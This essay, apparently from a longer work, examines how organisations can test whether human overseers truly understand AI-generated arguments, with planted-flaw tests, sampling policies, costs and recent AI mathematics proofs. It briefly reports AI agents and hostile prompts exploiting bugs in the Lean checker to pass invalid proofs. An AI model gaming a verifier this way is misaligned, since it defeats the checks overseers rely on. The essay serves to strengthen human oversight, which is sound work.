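This test measures something that comprehension tests can miss. In *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving*, edited by Weber and Savić (2025), Annie Selden discusses the difference between checking whether a proof is correct and comprehending one that a textbook or lecturer presents, which seem to require overlapping but somewhat different skills. In an early study, she and John Selden gave eight students four arguments that other students had written for a single theorem, and they judged the arguments' correctness no better than chance. Eight is a very small sample, but Davies also cites a study by Weber in which 28 mathematics students often accepted invalid arguments without recognising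 the flaws.

The overseer must say what is wrong with an answer, not just that something is wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that research on overseeing AI has paid far less attention to whether judges identify the real problem in an answer than to whether they correctly reject it. A judge who rejects a bad answer for a bad reason is right by luck and may not catch the next bad answer.

The double-booking fix shows how this can happen. Suppose the examiner adds that the replay of the busiest hour handled the bookings one at a time. The replay is then no evidence about people booking at the same moment, so the argument for releasing the fix everywhere fails. One overseer rejects the argument for this reason, and another rejects it because 40,000 bookings "isn't a big enough sample". Both are right to reject it, but the second objected to the trial, which was sound, and would probably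 reject a good argument for the same reason.

A planted-flaw test could run like this:

1. The examiner prepares several arguments, leaves some of them unaltered, and puts one serious flaw in each of the rest. A second person who knows the subject confirms that the flaw matters and that the unaltered arguments are sound.
2. The overseer hears that some of the arguments may be flawed, but not which or how many.
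3. For each argument, the overseer decides whether to approve it. If not, they point to the faulty step and explain why the conclusion no longer follows.
4. The examiner reveals the flaws straight away, before anyone can act on an altered argument.

The unaltered arguments keep an overseer from doing well by rejecting everything. Asking for the flaw's location also makes guessing much harder, since picking one of ten steps at random finds the flaw only one time in ten, while flipping a coin gets half the decisions right.

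Writing good flaws is the hard part. Recchia and colleagues built five collections of questions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with worked solutions in which experts had confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. To make some of the flawed solutions, they prompted AI models to introduce mistakes, then had experts review the results and sometimes rewrite them. An examiner could do the same. The collections focus on errors that lead to a wrong final answer, which is also the right choice for testing overseers, because missing a harmless slip in the algebra matters little.

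Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest a smaller version that would fit into almost any test. One of their sample questions asks students to explain a choice in a proof, which they could do just by matching symbols. The researchers therefore suggest presenting a poor choice and asking why the proof wouldn't work with it. In the lock argument, the examiner could propose that programs read from a copy made during a write. An engineer who knows that the lock kept readers away from half-written records will object at once.

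Planted flaws are limited to those somebody has thought of. If neither the AI nor the examiner knows about the nightly import, nobody will plant a flaw that involves it, and the overseer's good score will be little evidence of whether they would have found such a flaw.

### Failing in spite of understanding

A *false fail* is a fail by someone who understands the argument. The overseer may have forgotten it overnight. They may go blank because their job seems to depend on the result. They may also write slowly, perhaps in a second language, and run out of time at the third of five goals. Experts can fail by being too brief. An engineer who has removed twenty locks might write "single writer, readers use snapshots, fine", which a marker can't distinguish from a half-remembered slogan.

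The share of fails that are false depends on who takes the test as well as on how good the test is. Suppose, for illustration, that the test passes 90% of those who understand an argument and 10% of those who don't. If 50 of 100 overseers understand, 45 of them pass and 5 fail, while 5 of the others pass and 45 fail, so one fail in ten is false. If the hospital has a good team and 90 of the 100 understand, 9 of those 90 fail, and so do 9 of the 10 who don't understand. Now half the fails are false, although the test hasn't changed. In a strong team, a single fail therefore justifies looking again but not taking someone off the rota. Passes in that team are very reliable, since only one in 82 is false.

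Rechecking a fail means removing one possible obstacle at a time. An overseer who writes slowly can explain the argument aloud. One who went blank can try again on another day, when less depends on the result. The expert who wrote too little only needs someone to ask, "Why does a single writer matter?"

Memory is harder to deal with. The examiner can give the argument back to the overseer and ask for the reasons behind it. An overseer who gives them fluently understands the argument now, but may have only just worked it out, with the text in front of them and the examiner's question to focus them. Their answer shows ability, but it is weak evidence about whether they understood the argument when they approved it a week earlier, and the examiner can no longer get better evidence of that.

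### Good grounds without an argument to rebuild

Even a genuine fail doesn't show that the overseer was wrong to accept the verdict. The clearest example is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. It lets one party convince another that a claim is true while revealing nothing else.

Suppose 90 clinics need a software update that takes their computers down for a night. Each can have it on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. There are 200 pairs of clinics that cover for each other in emergencies, and no such pair may be down on the same night. The AI's verdict is that a schedule exists. The obvious proof would be to show the schedule, but the AI can convince the overseer without doing so:

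1. The AI takes its schedule and swaps the names of the three nights at random, so that every Monday might become a Wednesday, and so on. This keeps the schedule valid.
2. It seals each clinic's night in a separate box, and can't change the contents afterwards. (In practice, cryptography does the job of the boxes.)
3. The overseer picks one of the 200 pairs at random and opens those two boxes. They should contain different nights.
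4. The AI discards the boxes, swaps the names again at random and seals a new set, and the overseer picks another pair.

If no valid schedule existed, at least one of the 200 pairs would fail the check however the AI filled the boxes. The overseer would have at least a 1 in 200 chance of picking a failing pair each round. The AI might pass one round, or fifty, but its chance of passing 4,000 would be at most (199/200)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million.

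After 4,000 successful rounds, the overseer has better grounds for this verdict than most people have for anything they approve at work, but knows nothing more about the schedule itself. Each round showed them only two different nights whose names the AI had just shuffled, so they could have made up a list of such results themselves. They could not use these results to rebuild the proof that a schedule exists, and finding a schedule from scratch can be very hard. No known method is always fast for large problems of this kind.

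The method works for theorems too. One can translate the claim that a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million symbols into a scheduling problem like this one, which has a solution exactly when such a proof exists. In principle, an AI could convince an overseer that it had the proof without showing any of it.

The overseer can rebuild the argument that 4,000 random checks would almost certainly have exposed a false claim, and a sensible examiner would give credit for that. But this is an argument for believing the verdict. It would be word for word the same for any other set of clinics with 200 pairs, and it doesn't explain how these 90 clinics fit into three nights. A fail on the original proof therefore shows that the overseer lacks understanding, but not that they lack justification. An overseer who relies on a formal certificate from Lean is in a similar position, although anyone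 who wants to read that proof can do so.

The right response to a fail therefore depends on what the approval was based on. If it was based on a certificate or on checks like these, it can stand. In the lock case, there was no certificate, and the hospital was relying on the engineer to judge the argument. If the engineer can't rebuild it, and a second look confirms that they never understood it, someone else needs to review the change, though the change may still be safe.

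### Where rebuilding is strictest

Rebuilding is the strictest test of whether someone has the plan of an argument, because nothing on the page supplies it. For the other things an examiner might care about, a different test is often harder to pass, and a combination of results says more than any one of them:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rebuilds the argument but can't apply it to an example | The overseer knows the outline but not what its terms refer to |
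| Rebuilds the argument but misses a planted flaw | The overseer follows the reasoning and takes the premises on trust |
| Can't rebuild the argument but explains it well with the text in view | The overseer has forgotten it, or has only just understood it |
| Can't rebuild the argument but finds and explains the planted flaw | The overseer is good at checking steps and may never have needed the plan |
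| Rejects flawed and sound arguments alike | The overseer is suspicious, which is different from being able to find mistakes |

An examiner who has time to add only one thing to a rebuilding test should usually plant a flaw in the argument. An overseer who can't transfer McKay's method to strings of beads will seldom do any harm. But an overseer who can fluently rebuild a bad argument may be more dangerous than one who can't rebuild it, because colleagues will find the explanation convincing and stop looking for the nightly import.

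## What the test costs and when to use it

Planting flaws adds work to a test that already takes a lot of it. A single rebuilding test on the hospital lock would take about four hours of people's time, while an AI agent can write and explain the change in minutes. Preparing the test takes longest, because somebody besides the overseer has to understand the argument first. An organisation that receives many AI verdicts doesn't have time to test them all this way, so it has to choose which to test and how much of each argument to cover.

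### Where the hours go

Nobody appears to have published timings for a test like this, so the figures below are guesses. They cover rebuilding the lock argument, which is about a page long, after reading it.

| Part of the test | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the argument and deciding | Overseer | 30 minutes |
| Writing out the tree, the reasons and the follow-up questions | Examiner | 2 hours |
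| Rebuilding the argument and answering questions | Overseer | 1 hour |
| Asking the questions | Examiner | 15 minutes |
| Marking | Examiner | 30 minutes |

The overseer should study the argument anyway, so the test adds three and three-quarter hours. Rebuilding from hints would take longer, since the examiner also has to write the hints and try them on someone who hasn't seen the argument.

The two hours of preparation are needed only once per argument, however many people take the test. If ten engineers took it on the same argument, the total time per engineer would be just under two hours instead of nearly four. But overseers usually approve different verdicts, so they can seldom share the preparation.

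The test also delays the hospital's change by a day if the overseer rebuilds the argument a day after reading it and the decision waits for the result. The delay hardly matters for the lock. It might matter for the double-booking fix, because at the old rate of one double booking in 10,000, clinics that take 20,000 bookings a day would make about two more while they waited.

### How long experts take to read a proof

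For research mathematics, the study time alone can exceed everything in the table. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors, who said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average. One considered 50 hours not unusual, and another remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. By comparison, *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey-based estimate of the cost of peer review, gives a median of four hours for a first review, worth about US$179 in wages.

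AI-written proofs don't seem to be quicker to read. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 mathematicians met for two days to grade 39 AI solutions of up to 12 pages each. Each problem had three referees and most had four solutions, so a referee who read all four had about half a day for each. The later ones were presumably easier, because by then the referee knew the problem well.

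These figures are for refereeing, not for preparing to rebuild a proof. Greiffenhagen's editors said that referees seldom read line by line. One described looking for the "skeleton" of a paper, passing over the steps that seemed doable and spending a long time on the ones that didn't. That is close to what Hamami and Morris mean by reconstructing a plan, so the figures are a reasonable guide to the study time. They are probably a little low, because an examiner may ask about a part that a referee would have skipped, and because referees read trusted authors less closely. Referees do this partly because the author is responsible for any mistakes, but an overseer can't leave that responsibility with the AI.

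Better AI doesn't shorten this reading by much. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, yet makes dynomight only about 50% more productive at mathematics. As long as the work includes understanding the result, dynomight argues, there is a limit to how fast a person can go.

### Marking

Marking can be quick. In the study of 40-word proof summaries that Davies ran with two colleagues, judges made 1,573 comparisons, and the median comparison took 21.6 seconds. At that rate, marking all 143 summaries would take about 9.4 hours, or roughly four minutes each. The real total may have been higher, because a few slow decisions would raise the average without changing the median, and the judges also had to read the proof before they started.

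A full reconstruction takes much longer to mark than a summary. The judges made 11 comparisons for every summary. At that rate, if each comparison involved two page-long answers that took five minutes each to read, marking would take 110 minutes per answer. Comparative marking also requires many answers about the same argument, and a hospital with one overseer per verdict has only one. The examiner therefore has to mark that answer against the tree.

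Marking is manageable when the overseer has followed the AI's route. When the overseer has found a different one, the marker has to work out whether a new argument is valid. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests how well AI models grade university-level proofs, needed human grades for comparison. Its 48 expert graders had to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its route, and the work took them more than 1,000 hours. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. An organisation that did the same for its overseers would at least double its marking time.

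Abouzaid and colleagues gave their referees a rule that could save some of that time. A referee who couldn't decide whether a gap was minor had to ask whether a mathematician who knew the field could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. Someone marking a rebuilt argument can ask the same about the overseer. If the marker would trust the overseer to fill in the missing step unchecked, the step isn't worth a follow-up question.

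### What reviewers did when time was short

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs, and reported a computing cost of under $2,000 per problem. Somebody still had to check that the formal statements meant what mathematicians would take them to mean. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes the shortage of readers that followed the release. One statement, on a conjecture by Alain Connes, is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi say the right person could read it in an afternoon, but they expect a specialist to need days to judge whether its definitions are right.

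The number of audits a field can complete is the number of hours its experts have divided by the hours each audit takes. Making proofs easier to produce changes neither number. The same limit applies to rebuilding tests, which take more hours each because the overseer and the examiner both have to know the argument as well as the statement it proves.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) found that reviewers had produced 18 assessments by 27 August, with at least one for each of the ten chapters. No confirmed error in a main result had survived further checking. Sienicki and Sienicki had organised the review project and written some of its reports, so they were not independent of the record they assessed.

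The reviewers saved time mostly by checking less deeply. One assessment of Chapter 1 independently recalculated the main result's constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, but did not derive all the estimates behind it. In a rebuilding test, that would be like getting the 36 in McKay's proof right and leaving most of the tree blank. One reviewer of Chapter 8 found parts of the argument too compressed to check, and Sienicki and Sienicki classify that chapter as "verification incomplete", which means neither right nor wrong. They state that the record doesn't show that people have reproduced all ten proofs.

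Nor did the reviewers' hours go where the doubts were greatest. A public dispute about Chapter 4, the one on Connes's conjecture, began within a day of publication, yet the chapter had only one assessment. Chapter 5 had three, and their main reservations were about originality and credit. (Separate work has since confirmed that Connes's conjecture is false, as OpenAI's result implies.)

In Chapter 6, a reviewer objected to a formula that had been altered when software extracted the proof's text from a PDF. The original contained the probability that an event fails, written with a bar over the symbol. The software dropped the bar, which turned it into the probability that the event succeeds. The objection was sound for the altered formula, and the audit withdrew it once somebody looked at the typeset page. An examiner who pastes an AI's argument into a test paper could introduce the same kind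 of error, and then fail an overseer for being unable to rebuild a step that no longer made sense. Comparing the test paper with the original takes a few minutes and is worth doing every time.

Authors sometimes publish before anyone has rebuilt the whole argument. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that its author developed with AI systems and that went through several rounds of AI checking. The author calls it a preliminary report because nobody had yet rederived every long argument line by line, but accepts responsibility for it. An overseer who approves a verdict under time pressure could attach a similar note listing which parts of the argument they can rebuild and which they have taken on trust.

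### Testing part of an argument

The examiner can save time by testing a random sample of the nodes in the tree. Suppose an argument has 40 nodes and the overseer can't rebuild 8 of them. If the examiner picks 10 nodes at random, the chance of missing all 8 is 32/40 × 31/39 × ... × 23/31, or about 7.6%. So with a quarter of the questions, the examiner has a better than 92% chance of finding at least one node the overseer can't rebuild.

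The method works less well when the overseer has only a few gaps. Ten random questions miss both gaps 56% of the time when the overseer is missing two nodes, and miss the gap 75% of the time when the overseer is missing one. Random questions are good for identifying an overseer who is lost, but not one who has missed a single point, which could be the main idea.

Sampling also doesn't test whether the overseer knows how the parts fit together, because a question about a lower node, such as "What stops a program from reading a half-written record?", reveals some of the tree above it. An overseer could answer separate questions about the 36 triples, the rotation and the classes of one and still not know why anyone would prove the theorem this way.

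The test should therefore always start with the top of the plan. The overseer writes the main goals and the reasons for the first splits on a blank page, and then the examiner asks about a random selection of lower nodes. If the top of the 40-node tree has 5 nodes and all 8 gaps are among the other 35, ten random questions about those 35 have a 4.6% chance of missing every gap, and five questions have a 25% chance. The examiner should draw the questions after the overseer has finished studying, since an overseer who knew them in advance would only need to learn those answers.

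Testing only some of the nodes reduces the time for rebuilding and marking more than the time for preparation. The examiner still has to list all 40 nodes to choose from them, but needs detailed reasons only for the nodes in the test.

### Which verdicts to test

An organisation can also sample its verdicts. For example, ten engineers at a hospital might approve 200 AI verdicts a month, all about as complicated as the lock. At three and three-quarter hours per test, these are the total hours for four policies. The last total also includes study time, because the argument isn't part of the engineers' normal work.

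| Policy | Number of tests | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Test every verdict | 200 a month | 750 |
| Test a random 5% | 10 a month | 37.5 |
| Test only the ten with the highest stakes | 10 a month | 37.5 |
| Certify each engineer twice a year, all on one argument | 20 a year | About 4 |

Testing every verdict would take about five people working full time. It makes sense only where verdicts are rare and mistakes have very serious consequences.

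Testing **a random share** of approvals shows how well the team understands what it approves. Each engineer would take about 12 tests a year. If an engineer didn't understand a quarter of the arguments they approved, there is about a 3% chance that all 12 tests would fall on arguments they did understand. But any particular bad approval has a 95% chance of not being tested. Because the purpose is to measure the team, the hospital can test the engineer the next day without delaying the decision.

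**Testing high-stakes verdicts** protects particular decisions, so the test has to come before the change goes live. Mathematics journals also give important papers more scrutiny, according to editors in Greiffenhagen's study, although one pointed out that minor journals may sometimes referee papers better because their referees have more time. This policy depends on someone recognising the stakes. Removing a lock may change only a few lines, and a busy engineer could easily classify it as routine.

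**Certifying overseers** takes little work because everyone can take the test on the same argument, and the examiner can plant a flaw in it without touching a live system. But passing shows only that an engineer can understand that kind of argument when they expect a test. It gives little information about whether they understood the arguments they approved while busy at work.

A combination works better than any one of these. Li and colleagues did something similar when checking their AI judge's classifications of Euclid proofs. The two experts checked every error the judge had reported, but only a random 18 of the 371 proofs it had classed as different. They agreed with the judge on all 18, which is reassuring, but if 15% of those classifications had been wrong, a random 18 would still all have been right about one time in twenty. An organisation that tests a small random share should be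 just as cautious about a clean result.

For the hospital, reasonable rules would be:

1. Test the overseer before the change goes live if a mistake would be hard to undo and the approval depends mainly on the overseer's judgment. The lock meets both conditions.
2. Test a small random share of the other verdicts afterwards, including the ones that somebody has classed as routine.
3. Certify new overseers before they approve anything alone, and certify everyone again after a major change to the AI or to the system it works on.
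4. Skip the test where another reliable check covers the verdict and nobody will need to adapt the argument later. A theorem with a formal certificate often qualifies, once an expert has read the formal statement.

A rough calculation helps with borderline cases. If wrongly removing the lock would mean 200 hours of repairing records, a test that takes 3.75 hours saves time overall if it prevents at least one bad approval in every 53 tests. Nobody has measured how often the test prevents one, but a hospital that kept records of its tests could start to find out.

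### Would the hours be better spent looking for errors?

In three and three-quarter hours, a second engineer could search the code for every program that writes to the appointment records, and would probably find the nightly import. An overseer who spent the same hours on a rebuilding test might well pass it and approve the change. If the aim is to stop bad changes, looking for errors directly seems a better use of the time.

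There is some evidence that searching for errors can be efficient. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system in which an AI model proposes possible errors in a solution, then checks each one separately. The model was better at checking one specific error than at judging a whole solution, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compared with having the model vote repeatedly on whole solutions, the system reduced the number of invalid solutions human experts would have to review by 46% on average, at the same low rate of rejecting valid ones. It also found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they tried it on.

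A filter like this matters most when good arguments are rare. Suppose one AI argument in ten is sound and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. If it catches half of the unsound ones, experts have to read about 5.7 arguments for each sound one they find. If it catches 80%, they read about 2.9. The scoring for First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, also reflected the value of readers' time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank answer received zero.

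In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger says that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Gehrunger compares searches for counterexamples in 656 papers from before August 2026 and 137 from August and September. The share with a major error, one that required reworking a central claim, fell from about 6% to 1.5%. The 1.5% is only two papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

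The usual reply is that rebuilding also trains the overseer, while an error search improves only that one argument. Kallel and El Louadi make a related point about proofs. People who read a proof line by line used to learn its technique and also check in passing that the theorem was sensible. Both benefits disappear when software does the line-by-line checking. An engineer who has rebuilt the argument about the lock knows what to ask about the next lock. Experiments by Hodds and colleagues support this indirectly, since practice at explaining one's reading still helped with a different proof 20 days later.

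The reply justifies some rebuilding, but not much for any single verdict. Engineers can train without taking a test before each decision, and they also learn about the system when they search for errors. If the lock change goes live tonight and only one engineer is free, that engineer should look for other programs that write to the records rather than rebuild the argument.

With more time, it is better to start with an AI error search, because it takes little effort and may find a fatal flaw, in which case nobody needs to study the argument. Idrissi usually works in this order too, starting with other models' objections and then reading critically. People can then check the objections that look serious, and an overseer needs to spend a morning only on an argument that survives. By then the examiner also has a list of plausible objections that turned out to be wrong, and can use them as follow-up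 questions instead of writing new ones.

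## When the argument is beyond what people can rebuild

Some arguments have no errors that any search can find, yet would still take an overseer far longer than a morning to rebuild. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a 166-page proof that fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Gamburd reports that the Lean version has 616,000 lines. Reading them at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take 107 days. The AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise it, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title.

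An examiner has to understand an argument before setting a test on it, so the organisation first runs into the problem when it can't find an examiner, before any overseer takes the test.

### Three obstacles

An argument can be out of reach for three different reasons:

- **It is too long.** A person could follow any part of it and give the reasons for that part, but doesn't have time for all of it.
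- **It needs an idea that nobody has yet.** The reader lacks a concept, and so does everyone the reader could ask.
- **It has no plan that a person would recognise.** The reader knows every concept in it and can check every step, but can't find a reason for taking these steps instead of others.

The history of Euler's formula shows what a missing idea is like. In the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for a solid with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a sealed cubic hollow inside gives 4. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, point out that Euler had no formal way to exclude such solids in 1750 because the topology he needed didn't exist. Mathematicians took about another hundred years to work out the right definition. If Euler had received a modern proof that depends on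 counting holes, ten assistants could have helped him check it on more solids, but they couldn't have explained why the proof depends on holes.

More time or more people can reliably overcome only one of the three obstacles, length. A hospital that hires ten more engineers can expect them to get through more pages. The other two obstacles can also be overcome, when somebody has the idea or finds the plan, but nobody can schedule that.

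The three obstacles look much the same to an observer, because in each case a competent person reads for a while and gives up. People can easily mistake an argument that is only long and badly written for one that is beyond human understanding.

### A proof that was mostly long

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof but were getting little out of it. James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from the proof had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans". Any of the three obstacles could have caused those reactions.

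A related proof effort seemed much easier to follow. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to prove that similar breakdowns occur in two other systems of fluid equations, the Boussinesq and three-dimensional Euler equations. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that they posted the proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Gamburd cites Terence Tao, who recalled that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call.

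The half hour is a little misleading, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had already worked for most of a year on a programme that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had begun by hand. AI had written much of Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof too, and Buckmaster called the first version he received the most horrendous proof he had ever read. Lean had verified it by 22 August, and the pair spent the next two weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. The call was short because they knew the subject well and had already done the reading. It also covered only the main ideas, which wouldn't be enough for anyone to rebuild the whole proof.

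Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since done much the same work for OpenAI's proof. In September, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrote the first half of the construction. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* covered the rest in November. Lei and Ren describe the two papers together as a readable and accessible account of the whole proof and claim no original mathematics. They used AI tools to help prepare and polish the text.

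Two specialists therefore needed about two months, which suggests that the main obstacles were the proof's length and poor writing. Nobody had to invent a new branch of mathematics first, and Lei and Ren relate the proof's central device to several earlier constructions by people.

Their account also contains some evidence that they understood the proof and didn't just paraphrase it. They explain the innermost part of the flow with a new, simpler model. At one step they match a whole quantity where OpenAI matched only its largest part, and they leave out some of OpenAI's intermediate corrections to the pressure. People can seldom simplify a step safely unless they know what it is for. A rebuilding test would be harder, since they would have to explain the whole proof without their AI tools or their own text.

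### A short argument with no visible reason

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had the opposite problem. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move points according to polynomial formulas. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). Every polynomial map of this kind has a determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

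A counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Fable, appeared in July 2026. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that a brief calculation is enough to verify it. One way to check such a counterexample is to compute the map's determinant and then show that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse.

A good student could memorise the formula and repeat that calculation on a blank page, but couldn't explain where the formula came from. Tao said that, presented this way, the construction looks like a "massive miracle". He then wrote what he called a "digestion" of it, as an exercise for himself, which is the kind of work a rebuilding test requires. His example is encouraging, but most organisations have nobody like Tao to work through such constructions.

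Nobody knows how many AI arguments will be like this. Gamburd expects proofs that are unreadable, not merely unread, because training rewards proofs that the proof checker accepts, whether or not people can follow them. The Euclid experiment by Li and colleagues gives some evidence on whether AI arguments are diverging from human ones. For each pair of proofs, they divided the number of earlier results that both proofs cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites A, B, C and D, and another cites A, B and E, the overlap is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. The average overlap was about 0.68 between separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 0.37 between those runs and the human proofs.

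So the AI's proofs have a consistent style of their own. An overseer who can't find the plan in one of them probably won't get a more human proof by asking the same model to try again, but people can get used to a consistent style. Newer models don't always move further from human routes. By the AI judge's count, Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route from the human proof on 34 of the 465 propositions (7%), while GPT-6 Astra did so on 161 (35%). All of these models have presumably seen Euclid's proofs in training, so they may stay closer to human routes here than they would on a new problem.

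Another possibility is to rewrite the argument. In the 1980s Stan Letovsky worked on a program that replaced familiar patterns in other programs with named units, in the hope that the result would be shorter and easier to understand. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests doing this with AI proofs. An opaque proof may have an equivalent version that people would find much clearer, and Letovsky thinks size is a reasonable guide to which version is clearest, not counting the definitions in a shared library.

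Lei and Ren's papers are a useful check on this idea, because their readable account is well over one and a half times as long as OpenAI's original. Part I is about 180 pages and Part II is more than 100. Letovsky's measure could still be right for formal proofs, which don't need to be explanatory. But an AI that had learned to make its written arguments as short as possible might leave out the reasons an overseer needs. It would be better to instruct the AI to use concepts the reader already knows and to say why it divides each goal as it does. Even then, some arguments may have no version with a recognisable plan.

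### Whether to accept what nobody understands

Mathematicians have argued about this since September, and their positions roughly match different views on what an overseer should do when nobody can rebuild an AI's argument.

AGMAI, a group that surveyed mathematicians about how AI laboratories should publish results, wants laboratories to release proofs that nobody understands yet, and people to work on understanding them afterwards. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) recommends that when a mathematician fully understands a paper, that mathematician should submit it to a journal and give talks on it. When nobody understands the paper yet, the laboratory should have a model write the proof up in the normal style of a mathematical paper, formalise it where possible, and publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. The laboratory should also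 help pay for people to understand the result, with existing non-profit bodies deciding who gets the money.

More than 600 people replied to the survey, and AGMAI says a clear plurality supported the recommendations, though this may not have been a majority. The recommendations don't include a way to decide which kind a paper is. A rebuilding test would be one way. Mathematicians already use something similar when they give a talk and take questions, although the speaker has slides. According to Chuma and colleagues, Tao has complained that many AI results now come from people who can't give such a talk or answer questions about the work.

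DeMillo and Lipton reject the idea that an unreadable proof is a proof waiting for readers. They hold that it "fails to function as a proof at all". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they had argued that a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it and use it. Their new paper responds to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, 162 of them with a Lean proof. They make three objections:

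1. Somebody still has to check that the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend, as the trouble with Euler's solids shows.
2. People have to trust the checking program. During the summer of 2026, AI agents and hostile prompts exposed bugs in Lean that let invalid proofs through.
3. Even a perfect certificate gives people only one piece of information, that the proof passed. They can't take a technique from it and use it elsewhere.

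The first objection is right, but meeting it requires understanding only the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The second is a good reason to repair the checker and run the proofs again, but a weak reason to rely instead on human readers, who also make mistakes and would need months for what Lean does in hours. The third is the strongest, but it concerns what the proof is good for, and an overseer who has to approve the verdict "this theorem is true" needs to know only whether the theorem is true.

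Kallel and El Louadi think the 1979 argument survives in a narrower form. On their reading, the argument was only that readers make mathematics trustworthy, not that mechanical checking fails. That describes how mathematicians came to trust theorems when they had only readers to check proofs. It doesn't follow that a theorem Lean has checked remains doubtful until somebody reads the proof.

The case for accepting a certificate starts from the fact that nobody can check everything personally. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a trust bottleneck that Lean relieves. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász adds that the public benefits from a discovery whoever makes it. He compares a ban on AI mathematics to cancer researchers turning down a quick cure because they value the experiments. But he assumes the AI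 supplies a proof that people can read and study, so his comparison gives less support to accepting one they can't read.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a certificate shows whether a theorem is true but not what else people can do with the proof. DeMillo and Lipton have reason to worry about the health of mathematics. If 100 of the October manuscripts each took two specialists two months to read, as the Navier–Stokes proof did, the reading would take more than 33 years of one person's working time.

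### Dividing the argument among a team

When an argument's only problem is its length, the obvious remedy is to have different people rebuild different parts. This works best if somebody has written down exactly what each part takes from the others. Lei and Ren begin Part II with a list of six properties of the flow they construct in Part I. Someone rebuilding Part II has to know these properties but can take them for granted, without knowing how Part I establishes them.

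A tree of goals makes this possible in general. To explain why a goal is divided as it is, a person needs to know what each smaller goal establishes and why together they are enough to establish the larger one. Other people can know how to reach each smaller goal. So a team passes if every part has a person who can rebuild it and every split has a person who can justify it. The examiner has to test the splits as carefully as the parts.

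Engineers who each rebuild part of an argument can all pass the test and still miss an error in how the parts fit together. In the case of the hospital's lock, suppose one engineer rebuilds the argument that only one program writes to the appointment records, and another rebuilds the argument that every reader uses a finished copy. The second argument assumes that the program makes a new copy after every booking. The first engineer knows that it makes one every ten minutes, but doesn't know that the second argument depends on this. Both engineers pass, and the clinics see booked slots as free for up to ten minutes after each booking.

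In a mathematical proof, Lean would catch a mismatch like that. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation that a mathematician can now act almost like a programme manager, planning the structure of a project while people around the world fill in the gaps. They don't need to know each other because Lean checks that their pieces fit together.

Team rebuilding shows that people have understood every part of the argument and how the parts combine, but not that any one of them could vouch for the whole argument. It is also weaker evidence than the individual passes suggest. Suppose 20 people each rebuild one part, and each has a 2% chance of passing without having understood it. If these chances are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one part that nobody understands.

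Dividing the work doesn't help with the other obstacles. If one part needs an idea that nobody has, the person assigned to it will fail, however small the part is.

### Rebuilding the top and certifying the rest

The other fallback is to have one overseer rebuild the top of the plan, while formal certificates cover everything underneath. Mathematicians have accepted something like this for fifty years. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, people supplied the strategy, and a computer checked nearly two thousand cases. (The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.)

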